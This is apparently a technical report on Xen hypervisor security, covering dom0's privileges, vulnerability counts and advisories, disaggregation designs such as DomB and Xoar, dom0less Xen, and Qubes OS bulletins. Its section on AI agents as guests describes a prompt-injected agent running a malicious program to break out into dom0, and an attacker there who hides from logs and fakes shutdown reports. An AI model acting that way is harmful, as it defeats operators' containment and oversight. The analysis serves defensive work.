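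This matters most for a guest that checks the machine before exposing a secret to it. Such checks rely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts. Xen can give each guest a virtual TPM, which releases a decryption key only if the recorded fingerprints match a configuration the guest's owner trusts.

Murray and colleagues describe how this can fail. The machine starts, the fingerprints of the hypervisor and dom0 match, and the administrator creates a guest. The guest obtains its key and decrypts some data, which is then readable in its memory. The administrator then starts a new dom0 program, `memorysniffer`, which maps the guest's pages one after another until it finds the secret.

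No component malfunctioned. The TPM recorded the right fingerprints, the guest released its secret to a machine that was trustworthy at the time, and Xen granted a mapping that dom0 is allowed to make.

Having dom0 measure every program as it starts, as Sailer and colleagues proposed in 2004, is an obvious but only partial remedy. The new measurement would show that the machine was no longer in its trusted state, and the guest could then withhold its next secret. But the guest would already have decrypted the current data and could not take it back.

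A patch can't remove this weakness, because standard Xen's design allows dom0 to access the other guests. An attacker who gets root in dom0 therefore needs no further vulnerability to reach them.

### Where the known flaws were in 2011

For their 2011 paper *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Colp, Nanavati and colleagues searched the CERT vulnerability database and VMware's security advisories to see which routes attackers might take. They found 44 reported vulnerabilities in type-1 hypervisors, which run directly on the hardware. An attacker inside a guest could exploit 23 of the flaws in Xen.

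| Component | Running code | Denial of service | File access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device emulation | 8 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Driver back ends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| XenStore | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Management tools | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hypervisor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Dom0's services accounted for 21 of the 23 vulnerabilities, including ten of the eleven that let an attacker run code. Colp and colleagues used this count to argue for splitting up dom0. They calculated that doing so would have contained attacks through all 21.

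These figures are old, and even then Colp and colleagues warned that few flaws were known and that those might not be typical. The Xen Project published 13 advisories on 28 July 2026. Two concerned a tool in dom0 and nearly all the rest concerned the hypervisor. One of them, the *grant-table* advisory, describes a flaw in the operation that copies data between guests. Xen could check permissions on one page and then copy a different one, and an unprivileged guest might have used this to raise its privileges. One batch is a small sample, but the hypervisor is clearly not as free of flaws as a ratio of 21 to 2 might suggest.

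### Ways in from a guest

Device emulation produced most of the flaws in the 2011 count. If QEMU runs as root in dom0, a guest that breaks into its own QEMU process gains access to every other guest.

The Xen Project's list of advisories understates this danger because of how the project classifies flaws. The project's *x86 HVM I/O port list traversal* (2026) describes a list that QEMU can change while the hypervisor is reading it, which can crash the whole machine and possibly do worse. The project treats this as a vulnerability if QEMU runs in its own virtual machine or with reduced rights in dom0. If QEMU has dom0's full rights, the project classes the same attack as hostile management code behaving "as designed". The project stresses that this only relabels the problem, and tells users who have isolated QEMU not to move it back.

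Driver back ends take requests directly from guests. Tapdisk, a disk back end used with the XAPI management software, runs in dom0, normally as root. For each page in a transfer, the guest gives the first and last sector to use. The sectors in a page are numbered 0 to 7, but tapdisk did not check that the last number was 7 or less, so a guest could make it read or write beyond the shared page. Another faulty check let a request with too many segments overwrite neighbouring memory. According to the Xen Project's *Out-of-bounds accesses in Tapdisk*, published in September 2026, a malicious guest could run code inside tapdisk, and the patch was the only remedy. Since that code would normally have root in dom0, the attacker could then take control of every guest.

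XenStore is a shared registry in which guests and dom0's tools look up settings and set up virtual devices. Almost everything on the machine depends on it. Colp and colleagues judged that an attacker who took it over could start and stop guests and might reach their memory. A September 2026 advisory, the Xen Project's *oxenstored*, describes a milder flaw in one version of the service. Guests can register to be notified of changes, and the service fails to discard a guest's old registrations when it reconnects. By reconnecting repeatedly, a guest can use up the service's memory and disrupt the whole system, although Vates' *VSA-2026-038* (2026) notes that guests may keep running. Murray and colleagues' definition of a TCB covers only confidentiality and integrity, and this attack breaches neither.

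Management tools also read data that guests control. Pygrub, for example, searches a paravirtualised guest's disk for the kernel to load. According to the Xen Project's *Multiple vulnerabilities in libfsimage disk handling* (2023), pygrub runs as the same user as the management tools, which means root in a privileged domain, normally dom0. It reads the disk with libfsimage, a library derived from a very old version of the GRUB boot loader. An attacker with root in a guest can write a malformed file system to the guest's disk and restart the guest. When pygrub reads the disk, the malformed data makes libfsimage overwrite its own memory, and the attacker's code runs in dom0 before the guest starts.

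A Google researcher found the first of these flaws in the code for XFS, a Linux file system. The Xen security team fixed it but no longer trusted libfsimage to run as root on data from guests. The team added a mode that runs pygrub under a restricted user account, but kept it optional to avoid disrupting existing servers. In July, the Xen Project's *buffer overruns in libfsimage iso9660 handling* (2026) reported five more flaws, in the code for a CD file system. On the same day, the Xen Project's *pygrub is only supported in de-privileged mode* (2026) withdrew security support for running pygrub as root, because people had reported further flaws and the team expected still more. The accompanying patch only documents this decision, so administrators who still run pygrub as root have to change the configuration themselves.

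The flaws in pygrub and tapdisk both come from trusting numbers supplied by a guest, but Vates, which makes the Xen-based server platform XCP-ng, rates them differently. Its *VSA-2026-039* (2026) classes the tapdisk flaws as critical because tapdisk normally runs as root in dom0. *VSA-2026-025* (2026) classes pygrub's CD file system flaws as moderate because restricted mode limits what an attacker gains.

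Some guests can instead use pvgrub, which does the same job inside the guest, so a bug there gives an attacker control only of a guest they already control. Qubes OS avoids these particular flaws. It does not use pygrub, according to Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026), and it uses neither tapdisk nor oxenstored, according to Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-09-08* (2026).

### Ways in from outside

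Administrators already have the access that an attacker in a guest is trying to get. Colp and colleagues leave them out of their threat model because a hosting company has business reasons to stop its staff from misusing that access. Murray and colleagues include them because a customer who rents a virtual machine may not want to rely on the company's good intentions. Someone who runs agents on their own server is the administrator, so their concern is instead who else could act as administrator.

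More people may be able to take control of dom0 than the owner intended. XAPI lets an organisation give its staff different roles, and only the highest, pool-admin, can log in to the host as root. The Xen Project's *Multiple RBAC issues in XAPI*, published in April 2026, lists five ways around this restriction. For example, a vm-admin, who should only manage virtual machines, could present any file in dom0 as a virtual disk, attach it to a virtual machine and read or change it there. Another flaw let a vm-admin mark a virtual machine as part of the system, which could hide it from the management tools. Holders of any of the three lesser roles could gain the powers of a pool-admin, so only organisations that had assigned those roles were exposed.

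Software updates for dom0 install code that runs as root, so by Murray and colleagues' reasoning every guest also has to trust whoever builds and signs those updates. An attacker who got a malicious update accepted would not need to attack any of dom0's services.

The management tools usually receive commands over a private network, separate from the guests' traffic. This keeps guests away from the controls but does not stop an intruder who is already on that network. In July 2026 the Xen Project announced that some software kits for writing XAPI clients did not verify TLS, the protocol that encrypts a connection and confirms who is at the other end. A management program built with one of these kits might send an administrator's password to an impostor.

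### When the guest is an AI agent

An agent that can install software usually has root in its own guest, as in qubes-mcp. An attacker needs the same access to write a malformed file system for pygrub or send tapdisk a bad request. The agent could carry out such an attack without intending harm if a prompt injection caused it to download and run a malicious program.

An attacker who takes over dom0 gains control of the operator's defences together, including the firewall rules on dom0's network bridge and the settings that decide which disks each guest can use. The attacker also controls the other guests, which may hold customer data, the keys to the model's online service or other people's agents. The model's training does not protect those guests, because the attacker's program can run in dom0 without calling the model.

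An attacker with root access to dom0 can edit any logs kept there. Colp and colleagues sent their log to an append-only database on another machine. This preserves the record up to the break-in, but on a standard Xen server the attacker would control what dom0 reported from then on. Their log also covers only configuration changes, such as creating or pausing a guest. Reading a guest's memory changes no configuration, so an intruder could copy every guest's memory without adding an entry to the log.

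The operator may also be unable to stop the agent. Commands to pause or destroy a guest go through dom0, so an attacker there could report that the guest had stopped while it kept running, or start a copy under another name. To be sure of stopping the agent, the operator would have to use something dom0 does not control, such as the machine's power supply or the network switch it is connected to.

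## Splitting dom0 into smaller parts: the 2008 domain builder and Xoar

Dom0 gets much of its power over the other guests from building them, and in standard Xen every program running as root in dom0 shares that power. In 2008 Murray and colleagues moved the domain builder, the code that builds guests, into a small virtual machine of its own. Three years later Colp and colleagues broke up all of dom0 in a system called Xoar. Both are examples of disaggregation, which means splitting dom0 into several virtual machines that each have only the privileges they need.

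### Where to cut the domain builder

Building a guest takes five steps. The first two fetch the kernel image and a map of the guest's memory, and the last three fill that memory and launch the guest. Only the last three use operations that could expose or corrupt a guest, so only those operations must be kept from dom0's programs. Murray and colleagues compared three places to put the boundary between those programs and the trusted code, which has to check whatever crosses it in each case.

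| What the trusted part contains | What it has to check |
|---|---|
| All five steps | The number that identifies the new guest |
| The three privileged steps | The memory map, which can be large and has passed through untrusted code |
| Only the operations that map a guest's memory and set its registers | That each call, in its order and with its parameters, belongs to a proper build |

The last option has the fewest lines of trusted code before anyone adds the checks, but the two operations are so flexible that a program could use them to read any guest. To prevent this, the checking code would have to follow the whole building procedure and would be almost as complicated as the code left outside.

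If only the three privileged steps were trusted, the hypervisor's memory map would reach the builder through dom0. Although the hypervisor is already trusted, the builder would then have to validate the map, which is nearly as much work as fetching it again.

Murray and colleagues therefore chose the option with the most code. Dom0 makes one call to the builder and gets back a finished guest. The guest's number is the only argument that reaches a privileged operation, and it is easy to check. The builder also keeps nothing between calls, so an attacker can't put it into an unexpected state by making calls in an unusual order.

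### A builder without a disk

The new virtual machine, called DomB, runs on MiniOS, a minimal operating system that Xen's developers wrote as an example. MiniOS has no disk drivers or file system, and adding them would have put a lot of complicated code back into the TCB. Instead, a service in dom0 opens and reads kernel image files for DomB. DomB sends its requests through a page of shared memory and an event channel, so it doesn't need a network stack either.

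Dom0 can therefore give DomB a doctored kernel. To make this detectable, Murray and colleagues designed an extended DomB that loads the image into its own memory, takes a fingerprint of it, and stores the fingerprint in the guest's virtual TPM. In standard Xen, the builder and the virtual TPM did not communicate, so an attacker could have one kernel measured and another started. With the new design, a guest that started from the wrong kernel could not unlock secrets tied to the right one. If a guest had no such secrets and its owner never checked the fingerprint, the attacker's kernel would run undetected.

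After the builder moved out of dom0, dom0's programs could still use the old operations. Murray and colleagues removed these operations from privcmd, the driver that had offered them, and then had to repair the management tools that relied on them. Most of these tools needed only one page of a guest's memory, which they used to exchange messages with the guest. DomB adds grant table entries for such pages when it builds the guest, and a new driver lets programs in dom0 map pages that a guest has granted.

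Saving a guest to disk and restoring it involves all of its memory, so those functions would need a trusted service like DomB. Murray and colleagues did not try to bring back the mappings used for debugging, because a debugger that can read a guest's memory breaks the confidentiality they were trying to guarantee.

### A cut of one fifth

Murray and colleagues counted the lines of code in each part of the TCB, assuming a dom0 with as few programs as possible. The totals below are sums of their figures, in thousands of lines.

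| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| Dom0 kernel | 1,509.6 | 1,509.6 |
| Dom0 drivers, at most | 2,402.6 | 2,402.6 |
| C library | 705.0 | – |
| Python | 360.0 | – |
| Xen control library and xend | 29.3 | – |
| DomB | – | 9.7 |
| **Total** | **5,107.5** | **4,022.9** |

The TCB shrank by 21%, from about 5.1 million lines of code to 4.0 million. These totals include an upper limit for driver code. Without drivers, they would be 2.7 million and 1.6 million, a cut of 40%, so the reduction on a given machine is between 21% and 40%.

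Dom0's kernel and drivers stayed in the TCB because few machines then had an IOMMU. Murray and colleagues could have put the builder inside dom0's kernel, which was already trusted, but they kept it separate so that the kernel could be removed from the TCB once IOMMUs became common. By their counts, the hypervisor and DomB would then make up a TCB of about 111,000 lines, 46 times smaller than the original, plus some code to control the IOMMU.

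In the 2008 version, the TCB no longer grows when the administrator starts a program, an improvement that the line count does not measure. The `memorysniffer` attack no longer works, because a root program in dom0 cannot map a guest's pages. A guest's owner can check the TCB at boot and expect it to stay the same.

Root can still load a module into dom0's kernel, however. Murray and colleagues suggested that the kernel should report each new module to DomB, which would refuse it if any guest was running. They also cited an attack by Duflot and colleagues, in which a program running as root used System Management Mode, a special processor mode, to get around the operating system. Blocking this attack meant denying programs access to video memory, which rules out the usual Linux graphical desktop. This restriction hardly matters on a server but would be serious on a desktop machine.

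### Xoar's nine kinds of service VM

Colp and colleagues thought the 2008 design was a step in the right direction, but it lacked some of Xen's features and left dom0's kernel open to attack through its network drivers. They wanted a version that hosting companies could adopt without giving anything up. Xoar therefore splits dom0 along boundaries that already existed between its programs and reuses most of their code. Each part runs in a service VM, a virtual machine that does one job for the others.

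| Service VM | Job | Operating system | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapper | Starts the first service VMs | nanOS | Until the machine has booted |
| PCIBack | Finds and sets up the hardware | Linux | Until the machine has booted |
| Builder | Builds all later virtual machines | nanOS | Permanently, with restarts |
| XenStore | Keeps the shared registry | MiniOS | Permanently, with restarts of one half |
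| Toolstack | Carries out administrators' commands | Linux | Permanently, with restarts |
| NetBack | Drives a network card | Linux | Permanently, with restarts |
| BlkBack | Drives a disk controller | Linux | Permanently, with restarts |
| Console | Shares the physical console | Linux | Permanently |
| QemuVM | Emulates devices for one guest | MiniOS | As long as its guest |

NanOS is even smaller than MiniOS and contains only what is needed to create virtual machines. Colp and colleagues wanted the two components built on it to be simple enough for automatic analysis tools to check.

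Only the Bootstrapper and the Builder can access any guest's memory. PCIBack controls how devices are assigned, which is nearly as dangerous. Xoar destroys the Bootstrapper and PCIBack before it starts any customer's guest, so a hostile guest can never communicate with the large amount of code that discovers and configures hardware.

Some newer network cards can present themselves as several virtual cards and give each guest its own, which makes NetBack unnecessary. But creating a virtual card while the machine is running requires PCIBack, so using these cards may mean keeping that highly privileged component in the TCB permanently.

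The Toolstack has much less power than dom0's management tools did. It requests new guests from the Builder and can manage only the guests it requested. The hypervisor enforces this limit, so a hosting company can give each customer a separate Toolstack. On a machine with enough hardware, each customer can also have a separate network card and disk controller, and share only XenStore and the hypervisor with the others.

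### Restarts and the divided XenStore

An intruder who compromises a service can use it for as long as it runs, which may be months. Xoar limits that time by taking a snapshot of a service VM after it starts but before it communicates with anyone, and regularly restoring the VM to that snapshot. The hypervisor keeps the original of every page that changes and restores only those pages, which takes between 4 and 25 milliseconds.

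NetBack and BlkBack restart on a timer. XenStore's request handler restarts after each request, when the hypervisor detects its reply. A compromised service VM could avoid restarting by never replying, so the hypervisor also sets a time limit.

A restart removes the intruder but does not fix the flaw, so an attacker with an automated exploit can break in again seconds later. Restarts are more useful against an attack that takes a long time to prepare, or one meant to stay hidden until another guest connects. They also let an administrator replace a vulnerable component without stopping the guests.

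XenStore was hard to restart because the whole system depended on the data it stored. Colp and colleagues divided it into XenStore-Logic, which handles requests, and XenStore-State, which stores the data and never restarts. If XenStore-Logic also checked permissions, an attacker who took it over could rewrite the entire registry, so a small monitor inside XenStore-State checks them instead.

Before XenStore-Logic reads a request, it must identify the guest that sent it to the monitor. Until the request is finished, the monitor allows only what that guest may do and restarts XenStore-Logic if it tries to switch to another guest. A guest that gains control of XenStore-Logic through a malicious request therefore still has only its own permissions. To get further, it must also break the monitor before the request ends.

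### Counting Xoar's trusted code

Once the machine has booted, the Builder is the only service VM that Colp and colleagues count as part of the TCB. Its 13,500 lines replace the 7.6 million lines of Linux in dom0. With the hypervisor's 280,000 lines included, the TCB shrinks by a factor of about 27, from 7.88 million lines to 293,500, and the hypervisor makes up 95% of what is left.

Colp and colleagues gave these figures because other researchers use them, but did not consider them a particularly good indication of security. They put more weight on which interfaces an attacker can reach and what each component is allowed to do. A large program that can read only one guest may be less dangerous than a small one that can read them all.

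The ratio also depends on how lines are counted. The 7.6 million figure probably covers the whole Linux source, including drivers for more hardware than any one machine has, and it leaves out the C library, Python and the management tools. If dom0 instead has the 5.0 million lines, programs included, that Murray and colleagues counted for an older version, Xoar's TCB is 18 times smaller rather than 27.

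The figure of 13,500 lines is also incomplete. PCIBack and the Bootstrapper are gone before a guest could attack them, but a backdoor in either could alter the system during startup. A guest that needs emulated devices must also trust its own QemuVM, which can map all of the guest's memory. The Linux kernels in NetBack and BlkBack stay out of the TCB only if an IOMMU limits what memory their devices can access, as one did on the machine Colp and colleagues tested.

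### What it means to contain a flaw

Colp and colleagues calculated that Xoar would have contained every flaw in their 2011 count except the two in the hypervisor, but "contained" covered several different outcomes.

An attacker who exploits any of the 14 flaws in device emulation gains almost nothing, because the compromised QemuVM has privileges only over the attacker's own guest.

The two flaws in driver back ends and the four in the management tools would still harm any guest that shares the affected service VM. An attacker who controls NetBack can intercept the other guests' network traffic but can't read their memory. One of the driver flaws sends BlkBack into an endless loop. Regular restarts would keep the disk working, though slowly, for everyone until the administrator installed a patch.

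The remaining flaw was in XenStore. Xoar did not have it, more because Colp and colleagues had rewritten XenStore than because they had split dom0.

A customer can limit which guests share a service VM by attaching a tag to a guest's devices. Xoar never lets guests with different tags use the same service VM. If an attacker breaks into a NetBack, the administrator can search Xoar's log for every guest that relied on it at the time. On standard Xen, the list of affected guests would include every guest on the machine.

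### The cost in speed and memory

Splitting dom0 had little effect on performance as long as nothing restarted. Network throughput fell by 1 to 2.5%, disk throughput hardly changed, and compiling a Linux kernel took less than 1% longer. Saving a large download to disk was 6.5% faster, probably because the disk and network drivers no longer competed within one virtual machine. The service VMs needed between 512 and 896 megabytes of memory, not counting the QemuVMs, compared with 750 megabytes for dom0 in a commercial product.

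Restarts reduced performance more. A large download ran 8% slower when NetBack restarted every ten seconds and 58% slower when it restarted every second. Each restart stopped network traffic for 140 to 260 milliseconds, which is at most 2.6% of a ten-second interval. The download slowed by more than that because TCP, the protocol that carried it, slows down when packets go missing and takes time to recover.

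Restarts slowed a busy web server more. It answered 3,231 requests per second on standard Xen and 3,182 on Xoar without restarts. With restarts every ten seconds it answered 2,273, which is 30% below standard Xen and a much larger loss than the 8% figure for that interval would suggest. With restarts every second it answered 883. The slowest request took 8 or 9 milliseconds without restarts and at least three seconds with them.

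### Shared kernels and chained attacks

NetBack, BlkBack, the Console and the Toolstack all run the same core Linux kernel, so a bug in that shared code may let an attacker into each of them, while a bug in one network driver affects only NetBack. Colp and colleagues suggested running different operating systems in different service VMs. That would help, but someone would have to maintain and patch all of those systems.

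Splitting dom0 forces an attacker to combine several flaws. The Builder takes requests only through XenStore, so an attacker in a guest has to take over XenStore-Logic before they can control the Builder. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of having a working exploit for any given component. The chance of getting through both is one in a hundred if the components fail independently, but still one in ten if the same bug opens both. XenStore and the Builder run on different small operating systems, so Xoar avoids having one bug open both on this route.

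An attack could also move from a service VM to the hypervisor, since every service VM can make hypercalls. The Xen Project's *correct buffer checks for DM_OP hypercalls*, an advisory published in July 2026, describes a flaw that only the software emulating a guest's devices can exploit. One hypercall needs two buffers, but the hypervisor did not check that the caller had supplied both. If one was missing, the hypervisor took its size from data that an earlier operation had left in memory. The caller could infer something about that data, which might belong to another guest, from the error it received.

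A second flaw announced that month could be more serious. According to CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN798* (2026), which reproduces the Xen Project's advisories, the hypervisor could delete a guest's memory-layout information while the guest's device emulator was still reading it. The likely results were a crash or a data leak, but an emulator in its own virtual machine might also have gained control of the host. An attacker who had broken out of a guest into the emulator could have used either flaw to continue the attack. The Xen Project still considers a separate virtual machine safer than a QEMU process in dom0, where the attacker would need no second flaw.

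Some attacks don't involve a service VM. The July advisories also cover an error in how Xen handles a guest switching between two versions of the grant table during another operation. An ordinary guest with more than one virtual processor might have used it to take over the host. Since the hypervisor makes up nearly all of Xoar's TCB, splitting dom0 further would not help against flaws like this one.

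### What Xen adopted

Xen's developers took up several of these ideas separately. In *Xen 3.3 Feature*, Thibault presented stub domains, small virtual machines that each run one program taken out of dom0. He added a C library and a network stack to MiniOS so that developers could recompile an existing program and start it as a virtual machine. QEMU could run this way in Xen 3.3, released in 2008. Thibault described the goal as moving dom0's drivers, domain builder and device emulation into separate domains, much as Xoar did later.

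Stub domains address the largest group of flaws in the 2011 count. Later versions run QEMU on a small Linux system instead of MiniOS. The Linux Foundation's *Xen Project Delivers Xen 4.21, a Modernized Hypervisor with Broader Architecture Support* (2025) announced formal support for that arrangement in November 2025 and named Qubes OS as a project that benefits. Under the Xen Project's *Support statement for this release*, written while version 4.21 was in development, a flaw that affects only the stub domain or the guest it serves doesn't count as a security issue. This follows from the design, because such a flaw gives the guest no control over the rest of the system.

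Driver domains are the counterpart of NetBack and BlkBack. They date from work by Fraser and colleagues in 2004, and Qubes OS uses them for its network hardware. The Xen Project supports them on machines with an IOMMU. It warns that hardware limits make it generally unsafe to give a physical device to a completely untrusted guest, but still sees a significant benefit in using driver domains to move drivers out of dom0.

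How much a driver domain protects a guest also depends on the guest's own drivers. The disk and network drivers for Windows guests trust whatever the back end sends them, and the Xen Project does not treat the resulting bugs as vulnerabilities. An attacker who takes over a driver domain might therefore be able to take over the Windows guests that use it. The same warning applies to Linux's drivers for virtual keyboards, screens, sound and USB devices, but not to its disk and network drivers.

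XenStore can also run in a stub domain. Juergen (2024), a Xen developer, wrote on the project's mailing list that this works well and is the default in the Linux distributions openSUSE and SUSE Linux Enterprise. The latest version, Xen 4.22, adds a limit on how much of XenStore's resources each guest can use (Linux Foundation, *Xen Project Releases Xen 4.22, Strengthening Open Source Virtualization*, 2026). Moving XenStore out of dom0 would not have stopped a guest from exhausting those resources.

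### Why most servers keep an undivided dom0

The Xen Project's *Dom0 Disaggregation* page describes splitting dom0 as the original intention but "seldom used in practise". The main obstacle is the hypervisor's control interface. Stub domains and driver domains need only limited privileges, which Xen's developers designed for callers they did not fully trust. A separate Toolstack needs control hypercalls, such as those that create, pause and destroy guests, most of which the developers wrote for dom0 alone.

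Xoar used Flask, a security module in the hypervisor, to give each service VM only the hypercalls it needed. In 2013, Xen 4.3 extended this control so that administrators could give dom0's control hypercalls to other virtual machines. That December, the Xen Project's *Disaggregated domain management security status* (2013) warned that nobody had reviewed most of them for flaws that a hostile caller could exploit. Some could run so long that the whole machine stopped responding, and one could return leftover data from the hypervisor's memory. A virtual machine with partial control might be able to use such flaws to gain full control.

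The security team decided to handle these flaws in public as ordinary bugs, as long as the flaws left a split system at least as secure as an undivided one. It told people who had already split dom0 not to change back. But the decision meant that if a company chose a split design, flaws in the boundary it relied on would become public before a patch was ready.

In *XSA-77*, Beulich (2016) proposed extending this policy to all but four of the main control hypercalls. He wanted the project to stop issuing advisories for heavily split systems "which no-one appears to use", and added that any users should come forward and help improve them. This probably also discouraged new users, since few companies would build a product on an interface without security support.

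Little had changed by 2025. The Xen Project classed Flask as experimental and left it out of Xen by default. It also still excluded many control hypercalls from security support when a domain other than dom0 used them. The policy the project supported by default makes dom0 all-powerful.

The Xen Project's June 2026 advisory on domctl operations describes another flaw in this area. Some of these control operations can't run at the same time, so Xen uses a lock that covers the whole machine. With Flask in use, Xen sometimes took the lock before checking whether the caller had permission, so a less privileged virtual machine could stall the host. Vates' *VSA-2026-018* (2026) reports no impact on supported uses of the server platform XCP-ng, because XCP-ng lets only dom0 use these operations. Keeping dom0 undivided therefore avoids some of these flaws, but it leaves dom0 with far more power.

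Colp and colleagues also had practical difficulties, because Xen's code was often written as if dom0 did everything. Many permission checks only tested whether a virtual machine's number was zero, and the management tools looked for guests' disk images in the tools' own file system. Xoar also couldn't yet move running guests from one machine to another, which hosting companies do when they replace hardware.

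Nobody kept Xoar's code up to date. When a researcher asked in 2024 about porting it to current Xen, the available patches were for a Linux kernel from 2009. Juergen expected that Linux itself would need few changes, if any, but he directed the researcher to Qubes OS and two newer Xen projects. The company behind XenServer also once planned to split dom0, but XCP-ng, which descends from that commercial product, still kept the control operations in dom0 in 2026.

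### Running without dom0

One of the projects that Juergen recommended, dom0less Xen, removes the need for dom0 on machines whose guests never change. The Xen Project's *True static partitioning with Xen Dom0-less* explains that the hypervisor reads a list of guests at boot and launches them itself, several at once. The aim was mainly speed, because a motor controller may have to be running in less than a second, and waiting for dom0 to start Linux and its management tools takes several seconds.

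Despite its name, a dom0less system normally still starts a dom0, so that someone can monitor the machine and add guests later. But the guests on the developer's list don't depend on dom0, and the developer can leave it out. Without dom0, no virtual machine has special privileges, and each guest can directly drive the hardware assigned to it. The hypervisor has to contain the code that builds guests, which Xen's designers had deliberately kept out of it in 2003. But this code runs before any guest starts and works from a list that the machine's developer wrote, so a guest has no obvious way to attack it.

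The Xen Project designed dom0less for embedded systems with Arm processors, and Xen 4.13 included the whole feature, including the ability to assign devices to guests. Later releases have developed it further for similar machines. Xen 4.21 added support for separating the domain that controls the hardware from the one that manages guests, as part of an effort to make Xen easier to certify for use in cars. In July 2026, the Linux Foundation presented dom0less mainly as a feature for vehicles and embedded devices.

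A machine that permanently runs one AI agent in a guest with its own network card could use the same design, but a service that creates a new virtual machine for every task could not, because without dom0 nothing can create guests after the machine has started.

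## Qubes OS: what the security bulletins of 2011 to 2025 show

Qubes OS applies the idea of a divided dom0 to an ordinary desktop PC. Since May 2011 its developers have published a numbered Qubes Security Bulletin (QSB) whenever they learned of a flaw that affected its security. The bulletins up to August 2025 cover fourteen years, long enough to see which parts of a deliberately small TCB had flaws. About four in five concerned Xen, the processor or other components that the Qubes developers had not made.

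### What left dom0 and what stayed

In *Qubes OS Architecture*, Rutkowska and Wojtczuk (2010) wanted dom0 to run no code exposed to the outside world and very little that takes input from other virtual machines (VMs). Network drivers therefore run in a service VM called sys-net, and USB drivers in another called sys-usb. An IOMMU prevents the network and USB hardware from accessing other VMs' memory. Applications run in ordinary qubes. An attacker who breaks into the Wi-Fi driver from a hotel network controls sys-net, which gives them little more than control of the hotel's router would.

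The display stayed in dom0. Whoever controls the screen and keyboard can do anything the user can do in any qube, so Rutkowska and Wojtczuk saw no clear benefit in giving the display its own virtual machine. They concentrated on keeping its interface to the qubes narrow. Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization* page describes a program in dom0 that opens a window when a qube reports one and repaints it when the qube signals a change. The program passes keystrokes to a qube only while one of that qube's windows has focus, so a qube cannot read a password the user types into another.

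| Job | Where it runs | Could an attacker there control every qube? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Ordinary qubes | No |
| Network drivers | sys-net | No |
| USB drivers | sys-usb | Only if the keyboard or mouse uses USB |
| Device emulation | A stub domain for each qube that needs it | No |
| Disk back end | Dom0's kernel | Yes |
| XenStore | Dom0 | Yes |
| Display and window manager | Dom0, by default | Yes |
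| Qube management and qrexec policy | Dom0 | Yes |
| Checking and installing dom0's updates | Dom0 | Yes |

Rutkowska and Wojtczuk also planned to move the disk drivers and back end into a storage domain. Dom0 would have kept the encryption keys, so an attacker in the storage domain could have stopped the machine from starting but could not have read anyone's files. Qubes OS still lists the disk back end as trusted code in dom0's kernel.

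Where a driver runs affects what an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw in it. A bulletin of February 2021 reported faulty error handling in Linux's disk back end, and one of August 2023 reported a buffer overrun in its network back end. On Qubes, an attacker who exploits the network back end gets into a service VM and is still outside dom0, whereas the disk back end runs in dom0, so exploiting a comparable flaw there would put the attacker inside dom0.

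The project's list of trusted code also includes the programs in dom0 that exchange data with qubes. Besides the display program, these are the sound program, the qrexec daemon, a memory manager, a library that carries messages between virtual machines, and two services that receive updates and application menus. The Qubes developers wrote all of these themselves. They also rely on Xen, XenStore, the disk back end and RPM, which checks the signatures on dom0's updates. They admit that they trust this third-party code more or less "blindly", because they do not have time to audit it thoroughly.

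RPM is on the list because dom0 has no network access. Another qube has to download dom0's updates, and RPM stops that qube from passing dom0 a forged package. In March 2021 the project published a bulletin on several vulnerabilities in RPM.

The Qubes project puts its trusted computing base at hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Xen probably makes up most of that, since Colp and colleagues counted 280,000 lines in the hypervisor alone in 2011.

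### The display, still in dom0 by default

Some Qubes developers later came to think that the display should be moved out of dom0 after all. Marczykowski-Górecki and Marczykowska-Górecka give two reasons in *Qubes Architecture Next Steps*. Software that shares a graphics processor among several qubes is far more complex than an ordinary display driver, and they consider it too risky to run in dom0. They also don't trust Linux to keep a desktop user from gaining root, so they want something other than Linux to separate the desktop from the administration of the machine.

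Qubes now offers a separate GUI domain, but users must set it up themselves. Qubes OS's *GUI domain* page describes three versions. The simplest, sys-gui, appears as a full-screen window on dom0's display, so dom0 still controls the graphics hardware. The second takes over the graphics card. The third can serve the desktop to another computer, and the project recommends it only for testing because anyone who can reach its server can take control of the machine.

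Two of the known problems are that users cannot update dom0 from sys-gui and that the windows of some qubes do not appear. According to a copy of the instructions from August 2026, the set-up leaves the default display domain unchanged.

Moving the display out of dom0 does not necessarily remove it from the TCB. By default, the new GUI domain has full administrative rights over all qubes, so an attacker who took it over could still manage them all. The user can reduce these rights to read-only, but the domain would still draw the windows and relay the keystrokes of every qube it displays, so those qubes would still have to trust it. However, a bug in a graphics driver or window manager would no longer give an attacker direct access to dom0.

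### Who wrote the faulty code

De Gregorio (2026), in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, sorted all 109 bulletins from May 2011 to August 2025 by the origin of the flaw, using words in their titles. "Microcode" or "speculative" marked a processor flaw, "XSA" or "hypervisor" a Xen flaw, and "qrexec" or "clipboard" a flaw in Qubes's own code. A fourth group covered flaws in other software, such as RPM and the Linux drivers, that Qubes takes from upstream projects.

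By this count, 87 of the 109 bulletins (79.8%) concerned upstream components. Processors accounted for 24 of them, and Xen and other upstream software for 63. The other 22 concerned Qubes's own code. With so few bulletins, the upstream share is uncertain (95% confidence interval 71% to 86%).

The priority order in De Gregorio's rules had little effect on this result. When a title matched several groups, the rules put processor first and Xen second, so a bulletin about both Xen and the Qubes display counted as a Xen flaw. This could have inflated the upstream share, but only ten titles matched more than one group, and dividing each of those bulletins equally among its groups raised the share slightly, to 80.9%. De Gregorio also read 30 bulletins in full, including those ten, and disagreed with the main label of only one.

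The Qubes developers would have had to publish 87 bulletins even if they had never made a mistake in their own code. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk had accepted much of this risk from the start. They called the hypervisor the most security-critical element in the system and pointed out that nobody can sandbox it, because it creates the sandboxes. They also expected no formal proof of a hypervisor for ordinary PCs in the near future, so the remaining options were to audit the code by hand and remove features.

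An "ultra-secure" edition of Qubes that the developers imagined shows how hard it is to choose which features to remove. It would have supported only paravirtualised Linux guests and left out Xen's support for hardware virtualisation. But it would have kept Xen's memory handling for paravirtualised guests, the code that checks every change a guest makes to its page tables. Between October 2015 and May 2017 the project published four bulletins on critical bugs in that code. From version 4.0, Qubes moved towards hardware virtualisation instead, and by default its only paravirtualised qubes are now the stub domains that run QEMU.

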